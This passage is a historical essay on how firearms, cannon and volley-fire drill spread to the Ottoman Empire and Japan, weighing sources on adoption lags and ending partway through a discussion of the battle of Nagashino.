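# How fast firearms and European military methods spread to non-European powers, and what this suggests about technological leads

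## What spread, and how can its speed be measured?

Between about 1400 and 1850, the Ottoman Empire, China, Korea, Japan, Morocco, the Indian states, the West African kingdoms and many Native American nations adopted handguns, cannon and, more slowly, European ways of drilling soldiers. They did so at very different speeds, and some made their own guns while others kept buying them for generations. Historians can use this unusually long record to study what happens to a technological advantage once rivals can see, buy and copy the technology.

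### Handguns and volley fire

For most of the period, the infantry firearm was the matchlock, a muzzle-loading handgun set off by a burning cord. The early, light form was called the arquebus, and it was followed by the heavier musket, which soldiers at first propped on a forked rest. MLIT's *Firing a Matchlock Musket*, a guide from Japan's tourism ministry, explains how to fire one. The gunner pours gunpowder (saltpetre, sulphur and charcoal) down the barrel, drops in a ball and rams them down. He levels the gun, pours finer powder into a small pan beside the barrel and shuts the pan's cover to keep this priming dry and away from sparks. To shoot, he clips a lit cord to a curved arm, opens the cover, aims and pulls the trigger. This releases the arm, the cord touches the priming, and the flash ignites the main charge. If the pan is only partly full, the priming may flare up without firing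 the gun, which is called a "flash in the pan".

The soldier must repeat all these steps for every shot, with a burning cord close to loose powder. Japanese gunners saved a few seconds by carrying pre-measured charges, each with its ball, in small bamboo tubes, but the weapon was still slow.

Early smoothbore guns were also inaccurate. In 1988 and 1989 the provincial armoury at Graz, in Austria, mounted fourteen original guns from the sixteenth to the eighteenth century on fixed frames and fired them 325 times. Krenn, Kalaus and Hall, in *Material Culture and Military History*, report that the balls left the muzzle faster than sound, at about 454 metres a second on average, but lost speed roughly three times as fast as modern bullets do. At 100 metres, six of the ten long-barrelled guns with usable results scattered their shots so widely that hitting a target about the size of a standing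 man was a matter of chance. The frames removed human error, so the inaccuracy came from the guns themselves. A ball fired from a smooth barrel picks up an uncontrollable spin that makes it curve away, like a sliced golf ball.

A lone matchlock man is slow and inaccurate, and close to helpless once he has fired. Crowding many men together makes up for the inaccuracy, and they can make up for the slowness with volley fire, in which ranks or groups shoot in turn so that some fire while others reload. In the countermarch, which a Dutch commander described in a letter of 1594, each rank fires and then walks to the rear. If reloading takes *T* seconds and the unit has *n* ranks, it can fire a volley every *T*/*n* seconds. With a reloading time of 60 seconds, for example, ten ranks can fire a volley every six seconds. Each soldier fires no more often than before, but enemy cavalry no longer have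 a long pause in which to charge and reach the line.

The method requires a lot of practice, because a rank walking to the rear looks much like a rank running away. *Is The Military Revolution Dead Yet?* (Parker, 2022) describes Dutch soldiers drilling daily until they could stand fast while the men in front seemed to retreat. Officers could teach from picture manuals. Royal Museums Greenwich's *41. Musketeer. Drawing for the exercise of armes 1607. Cock your match* is a sheet by Jacob de Gheyn for one such book, and it shows a single movement of the kind described above.

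From the 1680s European armies switched to the flintlock, in which a flint strikes steel and throws sparks into the pan. Parrott and Ágoston (2025), in the *Introduction to volume III* of the *Cambridge History of War*, write that it fired faster and let infantry stand in close order, which was impossible while every man held a burning cord. Krenn and colleagues found no significant ballistic improvement across the whole span of their guns, although one rifled flintlock (with spiral grooves in the barrel) did shoot straight. Their finding is slightly at odds with a claim that Parrott and Ágoston quote from a specialist on South-East Asia, that by the early eighteenth century muskets had become accurate and powerful enough to drive elephants out of battle. Perhaps the improvement was in the number of balls fired from each metre of the line.

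### Cannon and fortresses

European founders at first preferred bronze for cannon because they could cast barrels with the methods they already used for church bells (Peifer, *Transfer of Military and Naval Technology 1325–1650*). But bronze needs copper and tin, which were both expensive. Cast iron was much cheaper once founders could make it reliably, and England, Holland and Sweden built export trades on it. However, an iron gun weighed more than a bronze gun of the same strength and was more likely to burst without warning.

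Crews loaded most heavy guns at the muzzle. A breech-loader had a separate chamber, which the crew filled with powder beforehand and wedged in behind the barrel. With several chambers filled, the crew could fire quickly, but gas escaped at the joint and weakened the shot, so the design suited light guns on ships and walls.

Early bombards were enormous. Mons Meg, which survives in Edinburgh, weighs over five tons and fired a 549-pound stone. In the 1420s, powder makers learned to form gunpowder into grains, which made it stronger and slower to spoil, and founders moved towards longer, smaller guns that fired iron shot. By one Italian historian's account, a French siege train in Italy in 1494 could do in hours what had once taken as many days.

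Tall, thin medieval walls could not withstand cannon fire, so Italian engineers developed the bastioned fortress in the early sixteenth century. Its walls are low, sloping and packed with earth, so that shot sinks in, and a wide ditch runs in front of them. Triangular bastions jut out at intervals, and guns on each bastion fire along the faces of its neighbours, leaving attackers nowhere to shelter. Outworks keep the besieger's cannon at a distance. Such a fortress could hold out for months and tie down a large army. Many books call the design the *trace italienne*, but Parker now wants to drop the term because he has searched for an early modern use of it, found none, and suspects that he coined it himself in 1972.

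### From China and back again

Gunpowder and guns both came from China, where alchemists had mixed gunpowder by the ninth century and the oldest surviving bronze guns date from the thirteenth century. According to Peifer, the recipe reached Europe in the thirteenth century through Mongol or Arab intermediaries, and European armies were using guns in war by about 1330. The earliest recorded late adopters were therefore Europeans, who later credited the invention to a German monk, Berthold Schwarz, for whom no contemporary evidence exists. Improved European and Ottoman guns later reached Asian armies, and by the sixteenth century Ming China was copying Western firearms. The economic historian Hoffman, in *The politics and economics of Europe's comparative advantage in violence*, finds European dominance by the eighteenth century surprising because armies in East and South Asia and the Ottoman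 Empire had long used the technology expertly. Guns and gunpowder thus spread in several directions, and "European" more accurately describes where a weapon reached a certain form than where the idea began.

### Was there a military revolution?

In 1955 Michael Roberts, a professor at Belfast, gave a lecture that framed the debate about these weapons' effects. He argued that a "military revolution" took place between 1560 and 1660. In his account, firepower replaced the lance and the pike, armies grew (in some states tenfold), commanders had to find new strategies for using these larger armies, and war placed heavier demands on society and government. Geoffrey Parker's 1988 book extended the thesis to siege guns, bastioned fortresses and warships. He argued that, together, these innovations let small numbers of Europeans gain control of more than a third of the world's land by 1775.

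Critics first disputed the dates. *The Military Revolutions of the Hundred Years’ War* places the transformation well under way by the middle of that war, which ended in 1453, while Jeremy Black has put the bigger changes after 1660. Parrott and Ágoston question the role of technology. They write that between 1450 and 1850 no single development in guns or powder improved speed of fire, range or accuracy so sharply that it made earlier weapons or tactics obsolete at once, as the breech-loading rifle and the machine gun later did. They allow a near-exception at sea, where purpose-built warships with heavy broadsides permanently outclassed converted merchantmen from the mid-seventeenth century.

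The Graz firings support them on the handgun. The firings are weaker evidence against Parker, whose case rests on several innovations working together. He now describes long periods of gradual change broken by short bursts, and thinks the innovations were first combined at the battle of Lützen in Germany in 1632. On either account, latecomers had time to catch up, because a ruler who acquired good muskets fifty years after his neighbour still got something close to the best available.

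### Lag and lead

This is why it pays to keep two words apart. A lag is the time between one power reaching a certain point and another reaching the same point. A lead is the advantage that the lag gives, and its size depends also on how fast the technology is improving. Suppose a weapon gets better by a fraction *g* every year. A power that is *L* years behind then fields weapons 1/(1 + *g*)^*L* as good as the leader's. If the improvement is a tenth of one per cent a year, a lag of fifty years leaves the follower with weapons 95 per cent as good. If it is three per cent a year, the same fifty years leave him with weapons less than a quarter as good. (Both rates are only illustrations.)

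The Graz evidence suggests that the flight of musket balls improved at a rate near zero. But in *Why Is It That Europeans Ended Up Conquering the Rest*, Hoffman collected prices from England, France and Germany and found that artillery, handguns and gunpowder became relatively cheaper between the fourteenth and the eighteenth century, mostly when compared with the cost of the labour and other inputs used to make them. *Prices, the military revolution, and western Europe's comparative advantage in violence (2011)* concludes that productivity in Europe's military sector grew rapidly long before the industrial revolution. Prices from three European countries cannot measure the gap with Asia, but they suggest that a gap could open even between sides with equally good guns, if one treasury could buy more of them. Parrott and Ágoston likewise judge that the greatest change in European artillery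 by the eighteenth century was that armies brought far more of it. In the same volume, a historian of India rates muskets from Punjab as equal to, if not better than, the standard British one.

### Four steps of adoption

"How fast did they adopt the gun?" has no single answer, because adoption is not one event. Four steps make it possible to compare one case with another:

- *First use*: a power's own forces, or men in its pay, fire the weapon in war. A gun that sits in a palace as a gift does not count.
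- *Own manufacture*: workshops under its control turn out working copies. They may still depend on imported metal, saltpetre or experts, and each case has to record which.
- *Mass use*: the weapon arms a large part of the fighting force, with enough powder and shot to keep it firing.
- *Battlefield parity*: its forces can meet those of the leading powers on roughly even terms with these weapons.

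The steps need not come in this order. A people with something to sell can buy guns for thousands of men without making any, and an army that has reached parity can lose it after a long peace. The steps can also be far apart in time. Ethiopian soldiers had some handguns by the end of the sixteenth century, but Parrott and Ágoston note that these remained secondary to spears and swords. Ethiopia had therefore adopted the gun fairly early if adoption means first use, but had not yet adopted it if adoption means mass use.

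Europe was also slow by the same measure. Its armies had guns by about 1330, but Parker dates cannon that could reliably smash walls to the 1430s and the first battle decided by musket volleys to 1632, three centuries after guns were first used there. Peifer estimates that siege artillery skills took five or six generations to spread across the continent. Western Europeans were also suspicious of handguns and took decades to become familiar with them, according to a post in Age of Revolutions (2026). A lag of fifty years between, say, an Asian court and "Europe" may be no longer than the lag between two European regions.

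A state may also have skipped a step by choice. Ming commanders tested Western guns but used them selectively, because horsemen with composite bows did better against nomads on the open steppe. Chinese cities already had earth-packed walls thick enough to resist cannon, so their rulers had little reason to pay for bastions.

### What the records do to the dates

The earliest surviving mention of a weapon is normally later than its first use, so a power with few surviving records can seem to have adopted it later than it did. Ambiguous vocabulary can make adoption seem earlier than it was. Arabic writers used the word *naft* for an older petroleum incendiary and then for gunpowder, and the historian Ibn Khaldun, writing about a century after a siege of 1274, described gunpowder engines there that most scholars now reject as an anachronism. Methods leave less evidence than objects. Parker accepts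 a date of 1595 for one description of Ottoman volley fire because the chronicler switches to the present tense only in that passage, as someone might who had just watched it.

Writers tend to credit gun manufacture to a particular person. Court chroniclers praise the ruler's foundry, European travellers credit the renegade who supposedly ran it, and neither may mention the local smiths. Surviving guns with a date and a maker's mark are better evidence, although an armoury can also hold guns that were captured or bought rather than made locally.

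Measuring mass use requires troop numbers, which chroniclers tended to inflate. Parrott and Ágoston caution that the sources giving early fifteenth-century Ming armies 250,000 to 500,000 men are not entirely reliable. European figures can also be too high. Historians often credit the Thirty Years' War (1618–48) with armies of 100,000, but most states typically kept up 50,000 or 60,000 men in total. Even an accurate count of soldiers does not show how many carried guns.

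Parity is the step whose date is hardest to establish. Accounts of battles are unreliable because victors boast and losers look for excuses. The day after Lützen, one of the two commanders wrote that nobody had ever seen or heard of anything like it. The outcome of a battle also depends on much besides weapons. In the first Anglo-Burmese war, of 1824–26, the East India Company lost far more men to tropical disease than to Burmese arms, so its casualties are a bad guide to the quality of Burmese muskets. A run of campaigns between the same two powers, with records from both sides, is much more reliable evidence than any one famous victory.

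## How long did the Ottomans keep pace with European guns?

The Ottomans are a good test of whether European guns gave an early and lasting advantage. They bordered Europe, took up guns early and made most of their own. They also fought the Habsburgs over Hungary and the Balkans, with long truces, from the 1520s to the end of the eighteenth century, and both sides kept records.

### From the first guns to an army of musketeers

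Historians often suggest that the Ottomans first fired guns in the last decades of the fourteenth century, but Grant, in *Osmanlı “Gerilemesini” Yeniden Düşünmek*, the Turkish version of a 1999 article on the idea of Ottoman decline, treats the question as open. Firmer evidence begins with the siege of Constantinople in 1422, and the first field guns appear at the second battle of Kosovo in 1448. Since European armies had guns by about 1330, the lag in first use was somewhere between fifty and ninety years. The lag mattered little, because even in Europe guns could not reliably smash walls until the 1430s. In 1453 the Ottomans breached the walls of Constantinople with cannon, the largest of them cast by a hired founder called Orban.

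During the fifteenth century the sultans formed their gunners into a permanently paid corps alongside the Janissaries, their standing infantry. The Janissaries were raised mostly from boys taken from Christian families and had begun as archers. In battle they stood behind a line of cannon chained together, a method the Ottomans had learned from their Hungarian opponents. Börekçi (2006), in *A Contribution to the Military Revolution Debate*, traces the Janissaries' use of firearms in this formation to the mid-fifteenth century.

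The number of Janissaries with guns is harder to establish. Süleyman I's chancellor put it at about 4,000 for the battle of Mohács in 1526, where the Ottomans destroyed the Hungarian army. The chancellor's brother, who also wrote a history of the campaign, put it at 10,000. Gábor Ágoston, who works from the Ottoman account books, says the Janissaries did not all have matchlocks until the reign of Murad III (1574–95). This fits the view that most Janissaries did not carry guns until the second half of the sixteenth century, after the empire's major conquests. If so, handguns cannot explain most of those conquests, although contemporaries on both sides credited the victory at Mohács to Janissary gunfire.

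The corps was also growing. Ágoston (2014), in *Firearms and Military Adaptation*, finds that the expansion began under Süleyman and accelerated during the wars of 1578–1611. At a council of war in 1605, an old cavalryman shamed his comrades by recalling that Süleyman had taken the fortress of Szigetvár with only 7,000 Janissaries, while they now had 20,000. Börekçi thinks the figure of 20,000 is plausible, since recent estimates put the whole corps at about 40,000 in the early 1600s. The number of Janissary guns in a major field army had therefore grown twofold to fivefold since Mohács, depending on which brother's account is correct.

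Even then, most Ottoman soldiers were not musketeers. Around 1603 Lala Mehmed Pasha, a commander on the Hungarian front, complained to the grand vizier that most of the enemy fought on foot with muskets, while most of his own men were horsemen and few were expert with guns. The government responded by sending more Janissaries and hiring musketeers from outside the corps.

### Foundries and powder works

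Grant describes an Ottoman arms industry that the state built, supplied and ran. The Ottomans had a cannon foundry by 1440 and set up a permanent one in Istanbul after taking the city. Belgrade, Buda, Shkodër and Timișoara also had foundries, and founders set up temporary works elsewhere when a campaign needed them. Chemical analysis of an Ottoman gun cast in 1464 shows that its bronze was of very high quality. The name of one type of large gun, *balyemez*, comes from Italian, which suggests that the design came from Italy.

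Gunpowder came from a similar network. In 1571 the works at Kâğıthane, outside Istanbul, made 17 tons a month. Baghdad had 14 works and Buda had 10, and Baghdad was supposed to send about 54 tonnes a year to the capital through Aleppo. The state built another works near Istanbul in 1678, after which it and Kâğıthane together made roughly 160 tonnes a year, partly with saltpetre from Egypt.

Ottoman powder production met the empire's needs until the middle of the eighteenth century, according to Ayduz's review of Ágoston's 2005 book *Guns for the Sultan*. In the later seventeenth century, however, the English observer Paul Rycaut thought that Istanbul made little powder and that some came from Europe. The account books are better evidence than a foreign resident's impression, though they cannot show how much powder commanders would have used if they had had more.

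The sources agree that the Ottomans depended on imported powder and guns in the later eighteenth century. They were buying powder from Sweden and Spain, and by 1765 they imported musket and pistol powder from the Netherlands and Venice. Their own powder works still used sixteenth-century recipes, while Europeans had been making stronger and more durable powder since about 1700. The Ottomans also imported large numbers of muskets and pistols. But in 1795 a powder works near Istanbul doubled its output within a year with the help of British experts, and Grant says that the empire then stopped importing powder altogether.

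Ammunition supply was a less visible weakness. A post on Weapons and Warfare, an unsigned military history blog, describes Janissary muskets as similar to Spanish and Venetian ones but made in more calibres than Austrian or Russian muskets. An army with many calibres has to carry many sizes of ball and get each to the right men, which can make it hard to keep even good guns firing.

### Volley fire in 1605

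Börekçi presented two pieces of evidence from the Long War of 1593–1606 against the Habsburgs that the Ottomans had learned volley fire. Historians had long assumed that they never did and that they suffered for it.

One is a chronicle by Abdülkadir Efendi, a secretary in the artillery corps who went on most of the major campaigns of his time. He records that on 23 July 1605 Lala Mehmed Pasha, by then grand vizier, ordered the whole army to practise before it marched on the fortress of Esztergom. The Janissaries lined up in three ranks behind the chained cannon, with their matches lit. The first rank fired, and then the second. The first rank bent down to reload, and the second did the same as the third fired over them. Then the first rank stood and fired again.

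Unlike in the Dutch countermarch, nobody had to walk to the rear, so the drill was probably easier to learn. It was also slower. According to Börekçi, an experienced sixteenth-century musketeer needed two minutes for each shot. At that rate, three ranks could fire a volley every forty seconds, and ten ranks one every twelve. The cannon in front presumably helped cover the gap between volleys.

The passage is strong evidence that the Janissaries practised volley fire. Abdülkadir was with the army, and his account shifts into the present tense, like the one that Parker dates to 1595. Börekçi ties this passage to the order of 1605. But the passage cannot show that the Janissaries used the method in battle, because it describes an exercise. According to the order, enemy spies should see the exercise and take warning.

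Börekçi's evidence from combat is a miniature by the court painter Nakşi, in a manuscript of poems made between 1603 and 1606. It shows three ranks of Janissaries facing European soldiers. The first rank is firing. In the second, one man pours powder down his barrel, another puts in a ball and a third has finished loading. The last rank waits with guns on their shoulders. Art historians had identified the scene as a battle near Nicopolis, on the Danube, in 1598. Börekçi dates the fight to late 1597 because the miniature includes an enemy officer in a tiger skin, whom a chronicler mentions as a captive brought to Istanbul in April 1598.

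Nakşi's miniature proves that a well-informed artist in Istanbul knew the volley-fire sequence by about 1605 and thought it belonged in a battle. Börekçi calls it "absolutely certain" that the miniature shows volley fire in action, which is too strong if he means that the Janissaries fired this way in 1597. Nakşi painted the scene at least six years later, seems to have combined two fights on one page, and may not have been at either. No written account of the fight mentions how the Janissaries fired. Börekçi is more careful with a miniature of 1558, in which Janissaries at Mohács kneel to reload while the rank behind them shoots. He accepts that they may simply have fired fast.

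It is unclear how the Ottomans came to use volley fire. They may have copied the Habsburgs, whose general Giorgio Basta recommended firing "in many salvoes" in a book of 1606, but there is no clear evidence that Habsburg troops did so before 1605. European deserters may also have taught them, since some veterans of the war in the Netherlands served the sultan in those years. Börekçi leans towards independent invention, because the Janissaries had fought in ranks for generations and a chronicler says that they fired "rank by rank" at Mohács. But nobody has found an account from before 1600 that explains how the ranks took turns. In any case, the Ottomans were practising volley fire within about eleven years of the Dutch letter of 1594, and before most European armies used it in battle.

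### Religion and oversized cannon

Ágoston argues that Ottoman decisions about firearms had little to do with Islam and depended on the interests, money and strategic position of the ruling elite. Kadercan, in *Strong Armies, Slow Adaptation*, also rejects the older cultural explanation for later Ottoman defeats, which held that religion and a misplaced sense of superiority blinded the sultans to new methods, so that they resisted reform through two centuries of defeat. He remarks that resisting for so long would have made them almost suicidal.

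Religion alone cannot explain why the Ottomans were slower to adopt new weapons in the eighteenth century, because they had the same religion and dynasty when they took up siege guns, field guns and the matchlock. They also learned from Christians in wartime. In 1595 the Habsburgs captured Esztergom from Lala Mehmed Pasha after concentrating their cannon on a single point of the wall, first in salvoes and then gun by gun. Lala Mehmed used the same method against the fortress of Eger the next year. Religion later entered the politics of reform, but *Onsekizinci Yüzyılda Osmanlı Ordusu*, Büyükakça's thesis on the eighteenth-century army, treats it as little more than a rallying cry for one faction in a power struggle in Istanbul.

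The claim that the Ottomans kept casting giant cannon while Europeans moved to light, mobile guns is harder to dismiss, but it is wrong for the early sixteenth century. Another post on Weapons and Warfare cites a register of the Istanbul foundry for 1522–25 in which 97 per cent of the cannon, 1,027 pieces, were small or medium-sized. The blog is a weak source, but the figure agrees with Ágoston's finding that even most Ottoman siege guns were much smaller than historians had assumed.

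By the later seventeenth century, the Ottomans lacked mobile field artillery like that of their enemies, and this lasted about a century, although they could certainly make small guns. The Habsburg general Montecuccoli, who beat an Ottoman army in 1664, wrote that its huge guns did great damage when they hit but were slow to move and load, and that his own advantage lay in lighter pieces. A victor's remarks call for some caution, but later evidence supports his. An army that captured fifty Ottoman guns at Orsova, on the Danube, in 1738 could take away only forty because of their weight, and Grant dates the first light field guns cast for Ottoman service to 1774.

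### Grant's waves and tiers

Grant wants to drop the word "decline" and ask where the Ottomans stood among arms producers. He uses the political scientist Keith Krause's division of producers into three tiers. First-tier producers, such as England and the Low Countries, invent new weapons. Second-tier producers adapt them, and third-tier producers copy existing designs without mastering the process of invention behind them. New technology spreads down the tiers in waves. The gunpowder wave began in the early fifteenth century and had spread widely by the middle of the seventeenth. A wave of smaller improvements followed from the late seventeenth century to the early nineteenth. These included the flintlock, lighter field guns and cannon bored from solid castings instead of cast hollow.

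In Grant's view, the Ottomans were third-tier producers throughout, so they could not have declined from the first tier. They came late to each wave of new technology, copied what they needed with foreign help and caught up. Comparing them with England or the Netherlands is misleading, because their main rivals were Venice, Poland, Hungary, Persia and later Russia. Persia imported its guns for much of this period, and its army had none when Ottoman guns routed it at Chaldiran in 1514. Even Russia learned to bore cannon only about ten years before the Ottomans did, from a Dutch prisoner its army had captured in Berlin in 1760.

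If the Ottomans kept the same place in the hierarchy, one might expect their lags to have stayed roughly the same. The dates that Börekçi and Grant give do not show this:

| Innovation | In use elsewhere | In Ottoman use | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated bombardment | Habsburgs, 1595 | 1596 | 1 year |
| Petard (a bomb for blowing in gates) | Habsburgs, 1598 | Similar bombs, 1602 | 4 years |
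| Bored cannon | Russia, early 1760s | Early 1770s | About 10 years |
| Flintlock as standard musket | Most European armies, about 1700 | 1790s | About 90 years |
| Stronger gunpowder | Europe, about 1700 | 1795 | About 95 years |

The comparison is rough because some innovations were easier to adopt than others. A general could copy a way of aiming cannon in a season, and the Ottomans learned the secret of the petard by capturing two, but a new standard musket meant re-equipping a whole army. The flintlock date is also too late for some troops, because the Ottomans had already adopted the Spanish miquelet, another lock that struck sparks from a flint. Even so, lags of ninety years make it hard to argue that the Ottomans were keeping pace. Ágoston, however, thinks the scheme's "third-tier" label underrates an industry that could mass-produce cannon and supply its own armies for centuries.

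Grant's most persuasive point is that the Ottomans could catch up when they decided to pay for it. By the 1790s they were boring cannon, casting light field guns and making modern powder. Grant places their real industrial collapse after 1850, when weapons began to change much faster and buying German rifles and guns became easier than making them.

### The defeats after 1683

Historians looking for a turning point have usually picked the naval defeat at Lepanto in 1571 or the failed siege of Vienna in 1683. Lepanto is a poor choice because the Ottomans built 150 galleys in five months, according to a report by the French ambassador in May 1572. After 1683, however, they lost Hungary.

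According to Grant, Ottoman muskets in the 1680s had a longer range than Austrian ones, so worse muskets do not explain the loss. Börekçi describes a consensus among specialists that the Ottomans struggled because long wars on several fronts wore down their supply, at a time when European powers had learned to form lasting alliances against the sultan. The next decades fit this explanation fairly well. When they faced fewer enemies at once, the Ottomans beat Peter the Great in 1711 and by 1740 had recovered territory from both Venice and Austria.

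Yet the number of fronts cannot be the whole explanation. Around 1600 the Ottomans were fighting the Habsburgs, the Persians and rebels in Anatolia at roughly the same time, and they still took Eger, Kanizsa and Esztergom. Their enemies or their own army must have changed by the 1680s. The claim that supply failed is also hard to reconcile with Ágoston's finding that the empire made enough powder until the mid-eighteenth century, unless the problem was moving the powder and feeding the men. According to Ayduz, Ágoston thinks the Europeans gained the advantage through better drill, command and administration. He gives the flintlock and the bayonet only a limited role.

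### The war of 1768–74

The war with Russia tested both the Ottomans' weapons and their organisation. It began well for them. In 1769 the Russians besieged the fortress of Hotin, on the Dniester, without enough heavy guns and had to withdraw. Ottoman artillery suited the defence of fortresses, where big guns did not have to be moved.

Russian commanders then began to form their infantry in squares, bring mobile field guns and rely on speed and the bayonet in open battle. The Russian general Golitsyn thought Turkish muskets were longer, stronger and made of better iron than European ones, but said the Turks used them slowly and were impatient to charge with the sword. He added that bayonets stopped such a charge but musket fire did not. Büyükakça argues that the Russians and other Ottoman opponents won more by adapting to steppe warfare than by applying Western methods wholesale.

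Grant concludes that Russia's victories owed more to tactics than to technology. Golitsyn's testimony about the musket supports him, and it is more credible because Golitsyn was praising an enemy's weapon. But Grant's dates weaken the conclusion for artillery, because mobile field guns were part of the new Russian tactics and the Ottomans had almost none until the year the war ended. The Russians also destroyed an Ottoman fleet at Çeşme in 1770, although its ships were larger and its guns comparable.

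The Janissaries had changed since 1604, when they practised with muskets three times a week in Istanbul. Aksan, in *Islam-Christian Transfers of Military Technology, 1730-1918*, describes a corps better known by 1800 for rebellion than for fighting, with payrolls so corrupt that officials had reason to leave the corps alone. Restoring discipline in such an army was far harder than replacing its muskets.

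### The four steps

On present evidence, the Ottomans first used guns between the late fourteenth century and 1422. By 1440 they were making their own, with some help from hired foreigners, and they continued to do so throughout the period, although imports of powder and handguns became important in the eighteenth century. Mass use took longest. The Janissaries reached it only in the last quarter of the sixteenth century, about 150 years after the first definite evidence of Ottoman guns, and the army as a whole had still not done so in 1603.

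How long the Ottomans kept pace depended on the kind of fighting. In sieges they matched or surpassed their neighbours from 1453 and could still take a well-defended modern fortress in 1605. In open battle they were at least equal at Mohács but were already showing strain in the Long War. One Hungarian historian counted 83 engagements, mostly small, of which the Ottomans lost 63. They could still win whole wars until about 1740, but had clearly lost parity in the field by the early 1770s. They therefore stayed close to their European opponents for roughly three centuries, and their muskets were still good when they fell behind.

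## How did Japan arm itself with matchlocks after 1543?

Japan, unlike the Ottoman Empire, was a long way from European gunmakers, at the far end of the Portuguese trade routes. It bought its first European guns from a passing ship, yet it was making its own within about two years. The country was then going through a long series of civil wars (1467–1600), in which regional lords called daimyō fought for land and eventually for control of all Japan.

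### Two guns on Tanegashima

The main source is the *Teppōki*, or "Account of Firearms", which the Zen monk Nanpo Bunshi wrote in 1606 for the lord of Tanegashima, a small island south of Kyushu. *A Reconsideration of the Introduction of Firearms to Japan* (Murai 2002) translates its most important passages. On the twenty-fifth day of the eighth month of 1543, a large ship arrived carrying more than a hundred people whom nobody on the island could understand. A Chinese passenger wrote in the sand that they were foreign traders. Two of their leaders then showed the island's lord, Tokitaka, a heavy tube two or three feet long that, by Nanpo's account, never missed a small target. Tokitaka paid an exorbitant price for two of these guns and had a retainer learn to mix the powder.

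Tokitaka also set several blacksmiths to copy the matchlocks. After months of work they had the shape right but could not close the rear end of the barrel. According to MLIT, a Japanese gunsmith wraps a sheet of wrought iron around a rod, forges it into a seamless tube and screws an iron block into the rear end. The block has to withstand the explosion, and Japanese smiths apparently had no experience of cutting a screw thread inside an iron tube. The next year more foreign traders landed with a blacksmith, who taught the method to one of Tokitaka's men at his request. In about a year, smiths on the island made several dozen guns.

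Nanpo wrote sixty-three years later, for the son of the man at the centre of the story, but Tsumura (2024), in *A Ship Arrived from an Unknown Country on a Fire-Bird Day*, finds good evidence that Nanpo had a record from the time. East Asian calendars named each day from a repeating cycle of sixty, and Nanpo dates the arrival to the twenty-fifth day of the eighth month and calls it a "fire-bird" day. In that century, that date was a fire-bird day only in 1543. Murai prefers 1542, because Nanpo also mentions a Tanegashima man who took a matchlock on a voyage to China in 1544, and the island could not yet have made any if the first ship came in 1543. But the man could have been carrying an imported gun, so Tsumura's evidence looks stronger, though a year's difference hardly affects the lag.

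Nanpo's larger claim, that guns spread from Tanegashima to the rest of Japan, should be treated with more caution because it flattered the family that commissioned him. Some Japanese historians think guns also came in by other routes, and one credits the Chinese pirate Wang Zhi with bringing the guns to Tanegashima. Murai thinks Wang Zhi carried the Portuguese there in his own ship. Tsumura doubts this because the islanders knew Chinese ships well, yet Nanpo says nobody could tell where the ship came from.

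### Older guns from the mainland

Guns had reached Japan long before the Portuguese did. *Instruments of Change* (Conlan, 2010) cites a diary that describes an official from the Ryukyu Kingdom (now Okinawa) surprising bystanders in Kyoto by firing a gun in 1466. Two years later, fighters at a besieged tower in the city fired what another diarist called a "flying projectile fire spear". Most early guns fired rounded stones, and some consisted of three metal tubes welded together.

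Conlan suspects that such guns spread through western Japan in the early sixteenth century, because battle reports from 1524 to 1552 list 82 men wounded by rocks, far more than before. This evidence is suggestive at most, because soldiers also threw rocks by hand and more than half of these wounds date from a single month.

The older guns never became common, even though Japan was at war for much of that time too, so war alone cannot explain why the matchlock caught on. The Portuguese gun was a better weapon, with a long barrel and a trigger that let the gunner keep his eye on the target. Japan's armies had also changed by the time it arrived.

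### Why copying was quick

Japan had many skilled ironworkers, and the smith who copied Tokitaka's guns was a sword maker. These ironworkers lacked one technique, which a single visiting craftsman could teach.

Merchants and priests then spread the knowledge. A merchant's apprentice from the port of Sakai learned to shoot on Tanegashima and, after returning home, was nicknamed Teppōmata, from *teppō*, the Japanese word for a gun. A priest took one of the Portuguese guns to Negoroji, a temple in central Japan, where metalworkers set up a forge. (Conlan says the Portuguese sold three guns on the island, one more than in Nanpo's account.) By the 1570s Negoroji had 300 marksmen. Kunitomo, in Ōmi province, also became a gunmaking centre, and a history of its gunmaking survives from 1633. Tsumura thinks its author worked from the *Teppōki* with some additions, so it cannot count as independent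 evidence.

Rival lords gave these workshops plenty of customers. A daimyō whose neighbour had guns risked losing his land, and no central government was strong enough to stop him from buying some. Many lords also had infantry ready to use them. Conlan's evidence is the pike, which first appears in Japanese documents in 1333 but hardly features in battle until 1467. Pikes are easy to make, but their use was delayed because lords needed regular taxes to keep foot soldiers together, feed them and train them to hold a formation. By 1543, lords who had built up such infantry could give some of their men guns instead.

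Japanese makers soon adapted the gun, using larger calibres and adding lacquered boxes that kept rain off the lock. Their customers also needed gunpowder, and Chinese smugglers supplied some of the saltpetre to make it.

*Biting the Bullet*, a reassessment of the evidence, describes Japan's adoption of firearms as haphazard. Many daimyō tried guns and then neglected them or used them badly. Even Oda Nobunaga, the warlord whom historians usually credit with a Japanese military revolution, took this hit-and-miss approach. Until 1575, every recorded action with firearms took place at a defended position, and the sources hardly mention guns in open battle.

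### How many guns?

Figures for production and for armies vary widely in reliability. Nanpo's "several dozen" is believable because it is so modest. Many books repeat that Nobunaga ordered 500 matchlocks in 1549, when he was about fifteen. If he did, he made little use of them as a standing force, since Conlan describes him hastily assembling a squadron of gunners for a battle in 1575.

According to one tradition, a single army in eastern Japan had more than 8,600 guns in 1584. A common estimate is that a quarter of the 160,000 men who invaded Korea in 1592, or about 40,000, were gunners. These figures are round or second-hand, but even half of 40,000 would be a hundred times what Tanegashima made in its first year or so, if "several dozen" guns meant as many as 200. The American writer Noel Perrin suggested that Japan made more guns than any European country, but this can only be a guess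 because production was spread across the workshops of rival lords.

### What happened at Nagashino?

In June 1575, at Nagashino in central Japan, Nobunaga and his allies defeated the Takeda, a powerful family known for its cavalry. In the familiar account, 3,000 gunners stood behind a stream and a wooden fence and fired in three ranks of 1,000, each shooting while the others reloaded. If this is correct, Japanese soldiers used volley fire in battle nineteen years before the 1594 Dutch letter describing the countermarch.

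The evidence for the three ranks is weak. They appear in a biography of Nobunaga that Oze Hoan wrote in the early seventeenth century. Ōta Gyūichi, who had served Nobunaga and wrote an earlier chronicle, mentions the gunners and the fence but does not mention firing in turn. Copies of his chronicle differ over whether there were 1,000 gunners or 3,000.

In another account, the men at the front did all the shooting while loaders behind them passed up loaded guns. Noordam (2023), in *Chinese Volley Fire and Metanarratives of World History*, counts this method as continuous volley fire too. It would have suited a hastily assembled force, because nobody had to change places and the best shots could stay at the fence.

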